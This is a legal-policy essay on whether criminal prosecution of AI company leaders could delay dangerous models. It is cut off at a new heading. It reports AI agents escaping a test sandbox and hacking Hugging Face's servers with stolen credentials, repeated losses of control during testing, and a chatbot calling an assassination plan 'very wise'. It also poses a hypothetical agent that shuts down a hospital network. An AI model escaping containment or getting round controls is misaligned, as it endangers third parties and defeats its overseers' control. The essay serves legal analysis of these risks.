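# Criminal liability for AI executives as a way to slow the spread of powerful models

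## The question and the terms it uses

Criminal liability for AI executives means that the state can convict and punish the people who run AI companies, including with prison, for what they do in building and releasing AI models. Some people who think the most powerful models are dangerous see this liability as a possible way to slow their spread. The question is whether dangerous models would appear later and spread more slowly if executives could go to prison for unlawfully building or releasing them. "Executives" here means anyone in a developer's leadership with the authority to start, stop or release a model, such as a chief executive, director or senior manager.

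As of December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged the leader of any AI developer over a model's training, release or behaviour. The closest case is in Paris. In May, the public prosecutor there asked investigating judges to place Elon Musk and his AI company xAI under formal investigation, partly over sexual deepfakes that its model Grok allegedly created, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The judges do not appear to have done so.

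### Civil and criminal liability

Civil liability is a duty to pay damages or obey a court's order. Both private people and governments can sue to enforce it, so a lawsuit by a state's attorney general is easy to mistake for a prosecution. In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that the state's attorney general returned to court in September to seek a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails. Texas has also sued the company and Altman, seeking court orders and financial penalties, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. California's suit, filed in November, concerns an earlier stage, when models are developed and tested. Telecompaper's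 *California sues OpenAI over dangerous AI models* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of deliberately doing this work without monitoring or safeguards, and calls a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a predictable result.

All three suits are civil, so Altman would not go to prison for losing in Florida or Texas, though a judge could jail him for contempt if he then defied a court order. A civil order of the kind Florida wants could still delay a model, perhaps sooner than any trial could, so prison is only one of the legal means of slowing models down.

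Criminal liability means exposure to conviction and punishment. With rare exceptions, only the state brings criminal cases, and it has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, stresses this difference in the standard of proof in NDTV's *Can ChatGPT Be Charged In A Murder?*

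A company can be a criminal defendant. Purdue Pharma was ordered to pay more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties in 2026 for its part in the opioid crisis, and Volkswagen was convicted over its cheating on emissions tests. But a company cannot be imprisoned, so it pays fines instead, and its owners bear most of the cost. The people who made the decisions can also be tried, but often none of them are.

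Two car cases in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, show that a company, its leaders and its staff can face different criminal liability. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, prosecutors in Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide. They argued that its executives knew of the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money, but the defendant was the company, and the jury acquitted it. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who investigators found had been distracted by a streaming device.

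### What prosecutors must prove

Most crimes consist of a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, or the mental element. The act can be a failure to do something the law requires. *Mens rea* comes in four main grades, and an offence's definition determines which one the prosecutor must prove.

- **Intention.** A man throws a stone at his neighbour's window because he wants to break it.
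- **Knowledge.** A man knocks down a garden wall to get more light. He has nothing against the greenhouse that leans on the other side, but he is practically certain that it will collapse.
- **Recklessness.** A driver sees children on the kerb outside a school, realises that one may step out, and speeds past anyway. Recklessness is consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk.
- **Negligence.** A driver has not had his brakes checked in ten years and has never given them a thought. He is unaware of a risk that a reasonable driver would have noticed. Criminal negligence usually requires a gross lapse, well beyond the carelessness that would lose a civil case.

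Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires awareness of the risk, and much of the argument about AI leaders depends on whether they had it. Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* frames the issue as whether the developer intended its system to facilitate wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks in its design. Prosecutors would look for evidence in test results, staff warnings and minutes of the meetings at which leaders discussed them. Choosing not to read such documents is a poor defence, because courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts (wilful blindness) as knowledge.

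A Californian case about two dogs shows how warnings can help prove criminal liability. Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs in an apartment building. People had told her that they were dangerous, there had been about 30 incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to control them. She kept walking them without muzzles until they killed a neighbour. According to Just Security, a jury convicted her of crimes including second-degree murder. After a dispute over that count, California's Supreme Court held that the malice it required could rest on her awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life, even if she did not intend to kill anyone. A model that has misbehaved in testing presents a clear analogy, though a dog's bite is a far more familiar hazard than anything a new model might do.

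Offences differ in how much a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind. Strict liability offences require no proof of fault, and legislatures tend to use them for regulatory matters such as the sale of contaminated food. By contrast, if a user commits a crime with a model's help, a prosecutor generally has to prove that the developer's leader meant to further that crime to convict the leader as an accomplice. Knowing that some customers will misuse a product is normally not enough.

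Harm offences and conduct offences also differ in when they apply. A harm offence, such as causing death by dangerous driving, requires the prosecutor to prove that the defendant caused a harm that has already happened. A conduct offence, such as drunk driving, punishes the forbidden act whether or not anyone gets hurt. This matters for delaying a dangerous model because a conduct offence could apply to an unlicensed training run on the day it starts. Under a harm offence, prosecution is possible only after the damage, so any earlier effect depends on leaders fearing prosecution.

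News reports blur the stages between suspicion and punishment. A charge is a formal accusation, and a conviction is a finding of guilt. In November 2026, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that an investigation need not lead to charges. This is also true of Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, which runs alongside the state's lawsuit.

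French procedure has a further stage, formal investigation, in which judges treat a person as a suspect based on serious or consistent evidence but have not yet decided whether to hold a trial. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, has been at that stage since 2024 over crimes that users allegedly committed on it. Blick's *Le patron de Telegram interrogé durant six heures à Paris* reports that judges questioned him for the fourth time in July 2026 and that his lawyers maintain that nothing supports the accusations. Musk had not reached that stage by late August, when the head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for his formal investigation in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

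People from AI companies have faced criminal charges, but for familiar crimes. In 2024 US prosecutors charged the chief executive of an AI start-up with defrauding investors (US Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). A former OpenAI engineer awaits trial in January, accused of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). The first defendant led a company and the second worked at a leading developer, but neither accusation concerns what a model can do.

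### How developers build models, and how models spread

An AI model of the current kind is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training is the process that sets them. Computers run the model over an enormous body of data, measure its errors, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, and training one takes a vast amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. That computation is a large part of the bill:

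computing cost of training = operations needed ÷ operations that a dollar buys

Both terms on the right change over time in ways that help whoever comes later. Better and cheaper chips increase the number of operations a dollar buys. Better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given result, by a factor called algorithmic efficiency.

A developer can release a finished model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on computers it controls and let users send requests over the internet, which allows it to refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy it, run it and train away its safeguards. A court order cannot recall those copies, so a threat of prosecution has to influence the leader of an open-weight developer before publication. The leader of a company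 that sells access can still respond to a threat after release. Models can also be dangerous before they are released, and California's complaint about the Hugging Face attack concerns models that were being tested.

"Slowing AI down" can mean delaying the most capable model or delaying its spread, which is growth in the number of actors who can train, obtain or run a model of a given capability. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability in January 2028 and ten others would reach it by January 2030. If fear of prosecution makes the first company's chief executive start a year late, the capability appears later, but no later than when the next undeterred developer reaches it. The ten others may still reach it by January 2030. If she instead trains the model on schedule but doesn't publish its weights, the capability still appears in January 2028, but everyone who was waiting for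 a free copy has to build a model, steal one or pay for access.

### Two meanings of "sovereign AI"

The phrase "sovereign AI" appears in discussions of both kinds of delay, with two unrelated meanings. In policy writing, it usually means state-backed models, which a government builds or commissions to keep the technology under national control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "sovereign" for an AI that pursues broad, long-range aims in the world without waiting for commands, unlike an "oracle", which only answers questions, or a "genie", which carries out an order and then waits for the next. A government could build an AI that fits both meanings, but a state-backed model can also be an ordinary chatbot, and a private company could build a sovereign in Bostrom's sense.

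State-backed AI limits who can be prosecuted in practice. A government that has paid for a model has little reason to let its own prosecutors jail the people who built it, and foreign prosecutors will rarely be able to arrest them. If a single autonomous sovereign could cause irreversible harm, punishing its maker afterwards would come too late, so the threat of prosecution would be useful only if it prevented or delayed the first such system. Slowing the spread of these systems beyond the first would be worth much less than slowing the spread of, say, a model that helps ordinary criminals break into computers, where each additional user adds to the harm.

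### The case for prosecution and the objection from falling costs

The case for using criminal law as a brake is a chain of five premises.

1. **A crime exists.** Some law forbids what the leader did in building, testing or releasing the model. It may be an old law, such as one against recklessly endangering life, or a new one of the kind that the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create. With the old laws, an awkward point is how much agreement among experts it takes before a risk counts as "substantial".
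2. **A leader can be held to it.** Prosecutors can prove the act and the mental element against a particular person at the top, and they can get that person into court. In a large company the engineer who saw the warning and the executive who approved the release may never have spoken.
3. **The threat changes decisions.** Leaders believe that prosecution is likely enough, and bad enough, to outweigh the money, the prestige and the fear that a rival will get there first.
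4. **Changed decisions delay models.** A leader who hesitates has to cause an actual postponement. The work might simply move to another company or another country, or carry on in secret.
5. **The delay is worth having.** The extra time has to buy something, such as better safety research or defences against misuse, and buy enough of it to justify the costs, among them the loss of useful models and the risk of punishing people unjustly.

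Each premise depends on the ones before it, so someone moderately confident in each should be much less confident in the whole argument. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This estimate is a little unfair to the argument, because most of the premises can be partly true. A threat of prosecution that restrains half of the leaders who matter, or only stops them from publishing weights, may still be worth making.

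The main objection is that, even if much of this is true, the delay will be temporary. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today and that the cost halves every year. After five years it would cost about $31 million. Prosecutors might have frightened the heads of the few companies able to spend $1 billion, but many more developers could now build the model, including some who are anonymous, abroad or working for governments. On this view, criminal law can hold back only the developers rich and visible enough to be first, and it stops delaying the model's spread once others can afford to train it.

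The strength of that argument depends on how fast costs fall and why. Part of the decline comes from research at the leading companies whose executives would face criminal liability, and others learn their methods through papers, departing staff and imitation. The threat of prosecution would delay cheap copies if it also slowed that research, but not if it only made the companies more careful about releasing models.

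## Whether present criminal law covers what developers' leaders do

No US criminal statute appears to forbid training or releasing a dangerous model in itself, so a prosecutor today would have to charge an older offence. The table lists the most likely offences, roughly as federal or typical state law defines them, and the element of each that would be hardest to prove against a developer's leader.

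| Offence | Act | Mental element | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised computer access | Entering someone else's computer without permission, usually to take information or do damage | Intention to get in | A human who meant the model to break in |
| Aiding and abetting | Helping or encouraging another person's crime | Purpose that the crime succeed | A leader who wanted the user's crime to happen |
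| Reckless endangerment | Putting others in danger of death or serious injury | Recklessness | Proof that the risk was substantial and unjustified |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Causing a death | Recklessness or gross negligence, depending on the state | A death that the leader's own decision caused |
| Fraud | Deceiving people about something important to get money or property | Intent to defraud | A specific claim that the leader knew was false |
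| False statements to federal officials | Telling a lie that matters to federal business | Knowledge that the statement is false and the act unlawful | A lie told to the federal government, since lies to the public don't count |
| Export-control violation | Sending controlled chips or technology abroad without a licence | Wilfulness | An export |
| Treason | Waging war on the United States or helping its enemies | Intent to betray | An enemy in the legal sense |
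| Seditious conspiracy | Agreeing to overthrow or resist the government by force | Intent to carry out the agreement | A plan to use force |

An intrusion by OpenAI's models and a shooting in Florida show how the first two offences work in practice.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by issuing commands to computers. They got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over some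 two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and commissioned an independent one. California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of state attorneys general pressed the company for answers.

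A human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. Suppose OpenAI had hired a security tester to attack a practice network, and he had gone outside it and used a stolen password to enter Hugging Face's servers because he thought this would help with the assignment. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. His harmless motive would not be a defence, because he meant to get in.

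In July, however, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law treats an AI agent as property, without legal personhood or a mind that could be guilty. The intention therefore has to come from a person, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Krook calls this kind of situation a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers can neither foresee nor control what they do.

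Older doctrines close part of the gap. Someone who gets a child or a deceived adult to commit a crime is guilty as if he had done it himself, and a court could easily extend that rule to an executive who ordered agents to hack a rival. Wilful blindness could help a prosecutor if leaders heard that agents were escaping and deliberately avoided learning where they went. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape before the attack, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The difference between those verbs matters greatly in a criminal court, because a leader who ignored the signs knew about the risk, while one who missed them was at most negligent.

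Even a leader who knew the risk would probably be safe from a hacking charge. Under the federal statute, recklessness can be enough for the damage done after entry, but the entry itself must be intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act punishes people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they knew they were acting without authorisation. Recklessness is enough for endangerment, but that offence covers only physical danger to people, so a leader who recklessly releases agents may be guilty of neither. The attack on Hugging Face put nobody's life at obvious risk. A prosecutor would have had a much stronger case for endangerment if the agents had shut down a hospital's network.

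The incident has probably made a repeat easier to prosecute, at least for offences that require only recklessness. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged that capable agents can now work around technical controls, so its leaders could hardly claim to be unaware of that risk in 2027. It is less clear what they knew before July. Bonta alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Prosecutors could use earlier incidents as evidence that the leaders knew of the risk, as they used the warnings about Marjorie Knoller's dogs at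 her trial, but only if the leaders had learned of the incidents in time.

Arizona's criminal investigation of AI agents in banks may partly test whether present law covers what developers' leaders do. According to NDTV, Attorney General Kris Mayes said her office was examining whether companies were breaking Arizona law on an ongoing basis. Conduct that continued after July would be a better target for prosecution than the Hugging Face attack.

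### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with the murders. A year later, after prosecutors had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General, 2026) bases the investigation on accomplice liability. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it.

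Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Very little help or encouragement can make someone an accomplice. Krook cites an English case, *R v Giannetto*, in which the court said that if someone tells a husband that he intends to kill the husband's wife, and the husband replies "oh goody", that is enough encouragement. He also describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot answered that this was "very wise", and police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge who sentenced Chail found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not address the liability of the company that made it.

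ChatGPT is not a person, so Florida must show that a human being or a company intended the crime to succeed. OpenAI denies that the chatbot encouraged anything. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). Even if the answers did help the gunman, someone who helps with a crime without knowing about it is not an accomplice.

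Two earlier prosecutions show how much evidence of intention US courts expect. Executives of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, had staff rewrite the advertisements to disguise what they were selling and coach customers on getting past the site's moderators. The chief executive and another officer pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three more. FedEx's 2014 indictment alleged that the company kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from federal agencies. But FedEx treated the pharmacies like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security draws three tests from the comparison: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them.

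OpenAI looks more like FedEx on the last two tests, since it offers ChatGPT to everyone and most people use it lawfully. Florida has a better argument on how detailed the help was, because a chatbot composes an answer for each user, which is more than a courier does with a parcel. But Backpage's employees knew what they were editing, while no OpenAI employee wrote the replies to Ikner or, as far as is publicly known, read them before the shooting.

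The subpoenas suggest that Florida may also be considering what OpenAI failed to do. Prosecutors asked for the company's policies from March 2024 to April 2026 on reporting crimes to the police, and its policies and training materials from the same period on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. They also asked for organisation charts for three dates, naming executives, directors and senior managers, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. The published list of requests doesn't include safety test results or minutes of leaders' meetings, which would be better evidence of what those leaders knew.

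Failing to report a dangerous user is a crime only if the law imposes a duty to report, and it is doubtful that Florida law imposes one on a chatbot company. If prosecutors charged manslaughter by culpable negligence, they would not have to prove that anyone wanted the shooting to happen. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students with a gun they had bought him. The school had shown them his violent drawing on the morning of the killings. They had a parent's duty towards one boy and a specific warning about him, whereas the head of a company with hundreds of millions of users would rarely hear about any one of them. A leader who personally overruled staff who wanted to report a user would be at much greater legal risk.

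As of December 2026, Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there. In September, Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He would have less need for such a law if the accomplice rule clearly covered OpenAI.

### The civil cases in Florida and California

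The civil cases have moved faster. In June, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier sued Altman and five OpenAI companies. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and he is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The complaint accuses Altman of reckless and wilful conduct, which the state has to prove only to the civil standard, though it sounds like a criminal accusation.

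Uthmeier filed the request for an injunction on 28 September as part of this civil case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). He wants the guardrails on new models to be independent of OpenAI, and he wants the company to keep minors off ChatGPT while the case continues (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). His motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion and an incident involving an Australian government health system (La Nación, *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*). No court appears to have granted the request. If one did, the company would surely contest a Florida judge's power to halt work in California.

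California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In the announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said that developers have a legal responsibility to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, even in testing. Smalley reports that he complained that the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Giving thin answers is not a crime in itself, but destroying or falsifying documents would be, and defying a court order to hand them over can be.

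The lawsuit that followed on 16 November names two OpenAI entities but not Altman, and leaves room to add up to 100 other defendants. California is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Relatives of the people killed at Florida State and survivors of the shooting are also suing OpenAI, which has asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims as having no basis in established law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court finds that ChatGPT's answers did not legally cause the shooting, a manslaughter charge from the criminal investigation would look very weak, since prosecutors would have to prove the same link beyond reasonable doubt.

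### Whether building a dangerous model is already reckless endangerment

A bolder argument is that the leaders of frontier developers are already committing a crime, even if no model has killed anyone yet. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have used as a template, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The argument is that by signing, they admitted knowing their work could kill people, and that they are carrying on without the consent of the people at risk.

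The argument does not depend on a high probability of harm. In *People v. Hall* (2000), which involved a skier who killed another man on the slopes, Colorado's Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial without being more likely than not, and that the size of the possible harm counts as well as its likelihood. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A man who fired a gun at a stranger with a 1% chance of hitting him would have trouble persuading a jury that the risk was not substantial.

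The defence's best reply is that nobody has established how likely the harm is. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from almost nothing to near certainty, and no past cases can settle the matter, as they can with speeding cars. The prosecutor has to prove both that the risk was real and that the leader was aware of it. A leader's public fears are good evidence only of awareness, since people can sincerely fear something harmless. This reply is much weaker when the danger is narrower and easier to measure. If a company's own tests show that agents escape from a certain sandbox once in every 50 runs, the jury can use that figure.

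The defence would also say that the risk was justified. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patient would otherwise die, and leaders of AI companies expect their models to cure diseases and make people richer. Many would add that a less careful rival will build the model anyway. A court might give some weight to the benefits, but it should ask what justified the particular step that created the danger. Possible cures for cancer would not justify leaving agents unmonitored if monitoring them would have cost little, just as the benefits of surgery don't justify operating with dirty hands. Bonta similarly argues in his public-nuisance claim that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

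A defendant could also object that the law didn't give fair notice. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give ordinary people a reasonable chance to know what they forbid, and judges are wary of extending an old offence to an industry that has operated openly for years. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 said that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", Hindustan Times reports. The order doesn't suspend state criminal law, but a defence lawyer would read it to the jury. The objection is weaker if a leader knowingly broke the company's own written safety rule.

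Lawyers for a developer might also point out that building software is a lawful business. This helps against an accomplice charge because it suggests an innocent purpose, but it does little against a charge of recklessness, since a person can be reckless while doing something lawful, such as driving.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general offence of reckless endangerment. In New York the basic offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of about a year in jail, and the felony version requires a grave risk of death and depraved indifference to human life. So the claim that building frontier models is endangerment in itself would probably fail in court, and even a conviction might bring a light sentence. A charge over one badly contained test that put identifiable people in danger would have a better chance. If someone died, prosecutors could charge involuntary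 manslaughter, which carries a much longer sentence. Jurors can still hesitate to convict, as they did when they acquitted Ford over the Pinto despite a known defect and three deaths.

### Treason, sedition and export controls

Some critics would call the race to build superintelligence treason because, in their view, a company building a system that could take power away from elected governments is in effect attacking the state. The Constitution defines treason narrowly, as waging war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". Conviction also requires either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act. Lawyers generally take "enemies" to mean foreign powers or forces in open hostilities with the country. Neither an AI model nor China in peacetime fits that definition, so even a leader who gave model weights to the Chinese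 government would more likely face charges of espionage, theft of trade secrets or illegal export.

Seditious conspiracy is an agreement to overthrow the government or oppose its authority by force. It requires no foreign enemy and carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. A jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, the leader of the Oath Keepers militia, of it in 2022. A chief executive who plotted with colleagues to use AI agents in a coup could be guilty of it, but fearing the loss of control of a model is not enough, because an executive who fears that outcome has not agreed to it.

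Export-control law is much more practical, but it gives prosecutors little to use against a leader who builds a dangerous model in the United States. Wilfully sending controlled goods or technology abroad without a licence can bring up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors don't need to prove that anyone was in danger. They have used the law against people accused of smuggling advanced chips to China, and export controls can keep chips away from some foreign developers. But a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps the weights there hasn't exported anything. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the rule exempted openly published weights anyway.

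### Lying about danger and creating it

A leader is probably easier to prosecute for lying about a model's safety than for making the model dangerous. A false statement has a date and usually an identifiable author. The prosecutor can compare it with the test results in the author's inbox and ask the jury whether he believed what he said. The jury doesn't have to decide how likely the model was to kill anyone. The lie can also be a crime even if no disaster follows.

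Prosecutors relied on fraud charges in two prominent cases involving unsafe products. Elizabeth Holmes's company, Theranos, sold unreliable blood tests that could have led patients to take the wrong treatment. In 2022 a jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator, but did not bring a homicide charge. The only individual they put on trial, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted.

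California's complaint already outlines much of a deception case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls while knowing that those controls were inadequate. He also says that it deliberately removes safeguards from models during training and experiments. OpenAI has an obvious answer to the second allegation, because developers often need to test a model without its safeguards to find out what it can do. And a prosecutor could not simply relabel the civil claim as fraud. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to convict anyone, so the prosecutor would need a specific one, such as a claim that no agent had ever left the sandbox, and proof that a particular leader knew it was false.

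Whether a lie is a crime also depends on who is lied to. Deceiving investors or paying customers to get their money can be fraud, and in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court held that the victim need not lose money overall. Lying to a federal agency can be a crime even if the liar gains no money. Lying to the public often isn't a crime. California's 2025 law on frontier models forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalties are civil. It also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, which gives prosecutors and investors more specific claims to check.

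Fraud and false statements are the existing offences that best fit the conduct of developers' leaders, followed by involuntary manslaughter where someone has died and the warnings were clear. Reckless endangerment could plausibly apply to a badly run test in a state that has the offence. Hacking and accomplice charges would need evidence that someone at the company wanted the break-in or the user's crime, and no such evidence has yet become public in either the Hugging Face attack or the Florida shooting.

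Fraud law doesn't cover a leader who is honest about the risks. If she tells investors and officials that her next model might escape and kill people, and then trains it anyway, she has deceived nobody. Her candour might still slow her down if investors withdraw or a regulator steps in, but other leaders might then learn to say as little as possible about what their models can do.

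## How guilt reaches a person at the head of a company

It is usually easier to convict a company than the person who runs it. In the US federal courts, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, as Greenberg and Brotman (2014) explain in *Strict Vicarious Criminal Liability for Corporations and Corporate Executives*. A salesman who bribes a customer can make his employer guilty even if the employer had told him not to. English law is narrower and requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within his authority, according to Slabe (2026) in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. In both systems an individual's crime can make the company guilty, but the chief executive isn't guilty just because the company is. To convict her, prosecutors have to prove something about what she herself did, knew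 or failed to do.

### The problem of many hands

Recklessness is hard to prove in a large company, because staff divide up both the decisions and the knowledge. Suppose one engineer at an AI developer knows that a sandbox has a hole in it, and another knows that the model looks for holes when it gets stuck. A vice-president who knows neither fact approves the test, and the model escapes. Anyone who knew both facts and approved the test would have been reckless, but nobody knew both. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Krook expects AI agents to make it worse, since a harmful act can result from several agents interacting as well as from several people's instructions.

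Courts have sometimes convicted a company by adding together what its employees knew. A US appeals court allowed this in 1987, after Bank of New England failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. But prosecutors can't convict an AI company's vice-president by adding its engineers' knowledge to hers.

In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, Buell (2024), a law professor at Duke, studied the cases that followed three financial scandals, over mortgage securities, interest-rate benchmarks and currency trading. Nearly 60 criminal cases produced 13 prison sentences, although US federal prosecutors normally convict almost everyone they charge. The comparison is rough, since a convicted defendant may avoid prison, but the gap is large. Buell explains that the best evidence tends to concern junior staff, and jurors often sympathise with a trader who says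 he was just doing his job and blames his bosses. Evidence against the bosses is weaker because they were further from the act.

The problem should be less severe when an AI company releases a major model than when a test goes wrong. A release is a single event, and somebody senior normally has to approve it. An escape like the one in July may result from dozens of small choices about credentials, monitoring and network settings, most of which a chief executive never sees.

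### Taking part and looking away

One example can show how the legal routes to convicting a leader differ. The safety team at an AI company sends its chief executive a memo reporting that the company's new agent broke into computers outside the test network three times in 100 trial runs. The team asks for three more months to find out why. She reads the memo and approves the release the next day. Six weeks later, a customer's copy of the agent, while doing a routine job, breaks into a hospital's network and shuts the network down, and two patients die.

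The usual route is direct participation. A leader is guilty if she commits the crime herself, orders it or helps with it, with the state of mind the offence requires. In the example, the leader approved the release herself and the memo shows that she knew of the risk, so prosecutors could consider involuntary manslaughter. They would still have to prove that the risk was unjustified and that the release caused the deaths, even though a customer was running the agent by then.

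Direct participation has led to the longest sentences. Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, which shipped peanut products that he knew had tested positive for salmonella. Officials linked nine deaths to the outbreak. A jury convicted him in 2014 of fraud and food offences, not of causing the deaths, and a judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison. Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, got one year for conspiring to break mine-safety rules before an explosion killed 29 miners. Such convictions are rare at large companies. Buell observes that when a major scandal sends someone senior to prison, it tends to be the leader of a nearly one-person fraud, such as Bernard Madoff or Sam Bankman-Fried.

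Wilful blindness can count as knowledge, but the test the Supreme Court set out in 2011 is demanding. The leader must have believed the fact was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Bernard Ebbers, chief executive of the telecoms company WorldCom, said he had known nothing of its $11 billion accounting fraud. The judge let the jury consider whether he had consciously avoided the facts. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can count how many leaders have been convicted on this basis. The prosecutor in the example doesn't need to prove wilful blindness, because the chief executive read the memo.

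### The responsible corporate officer

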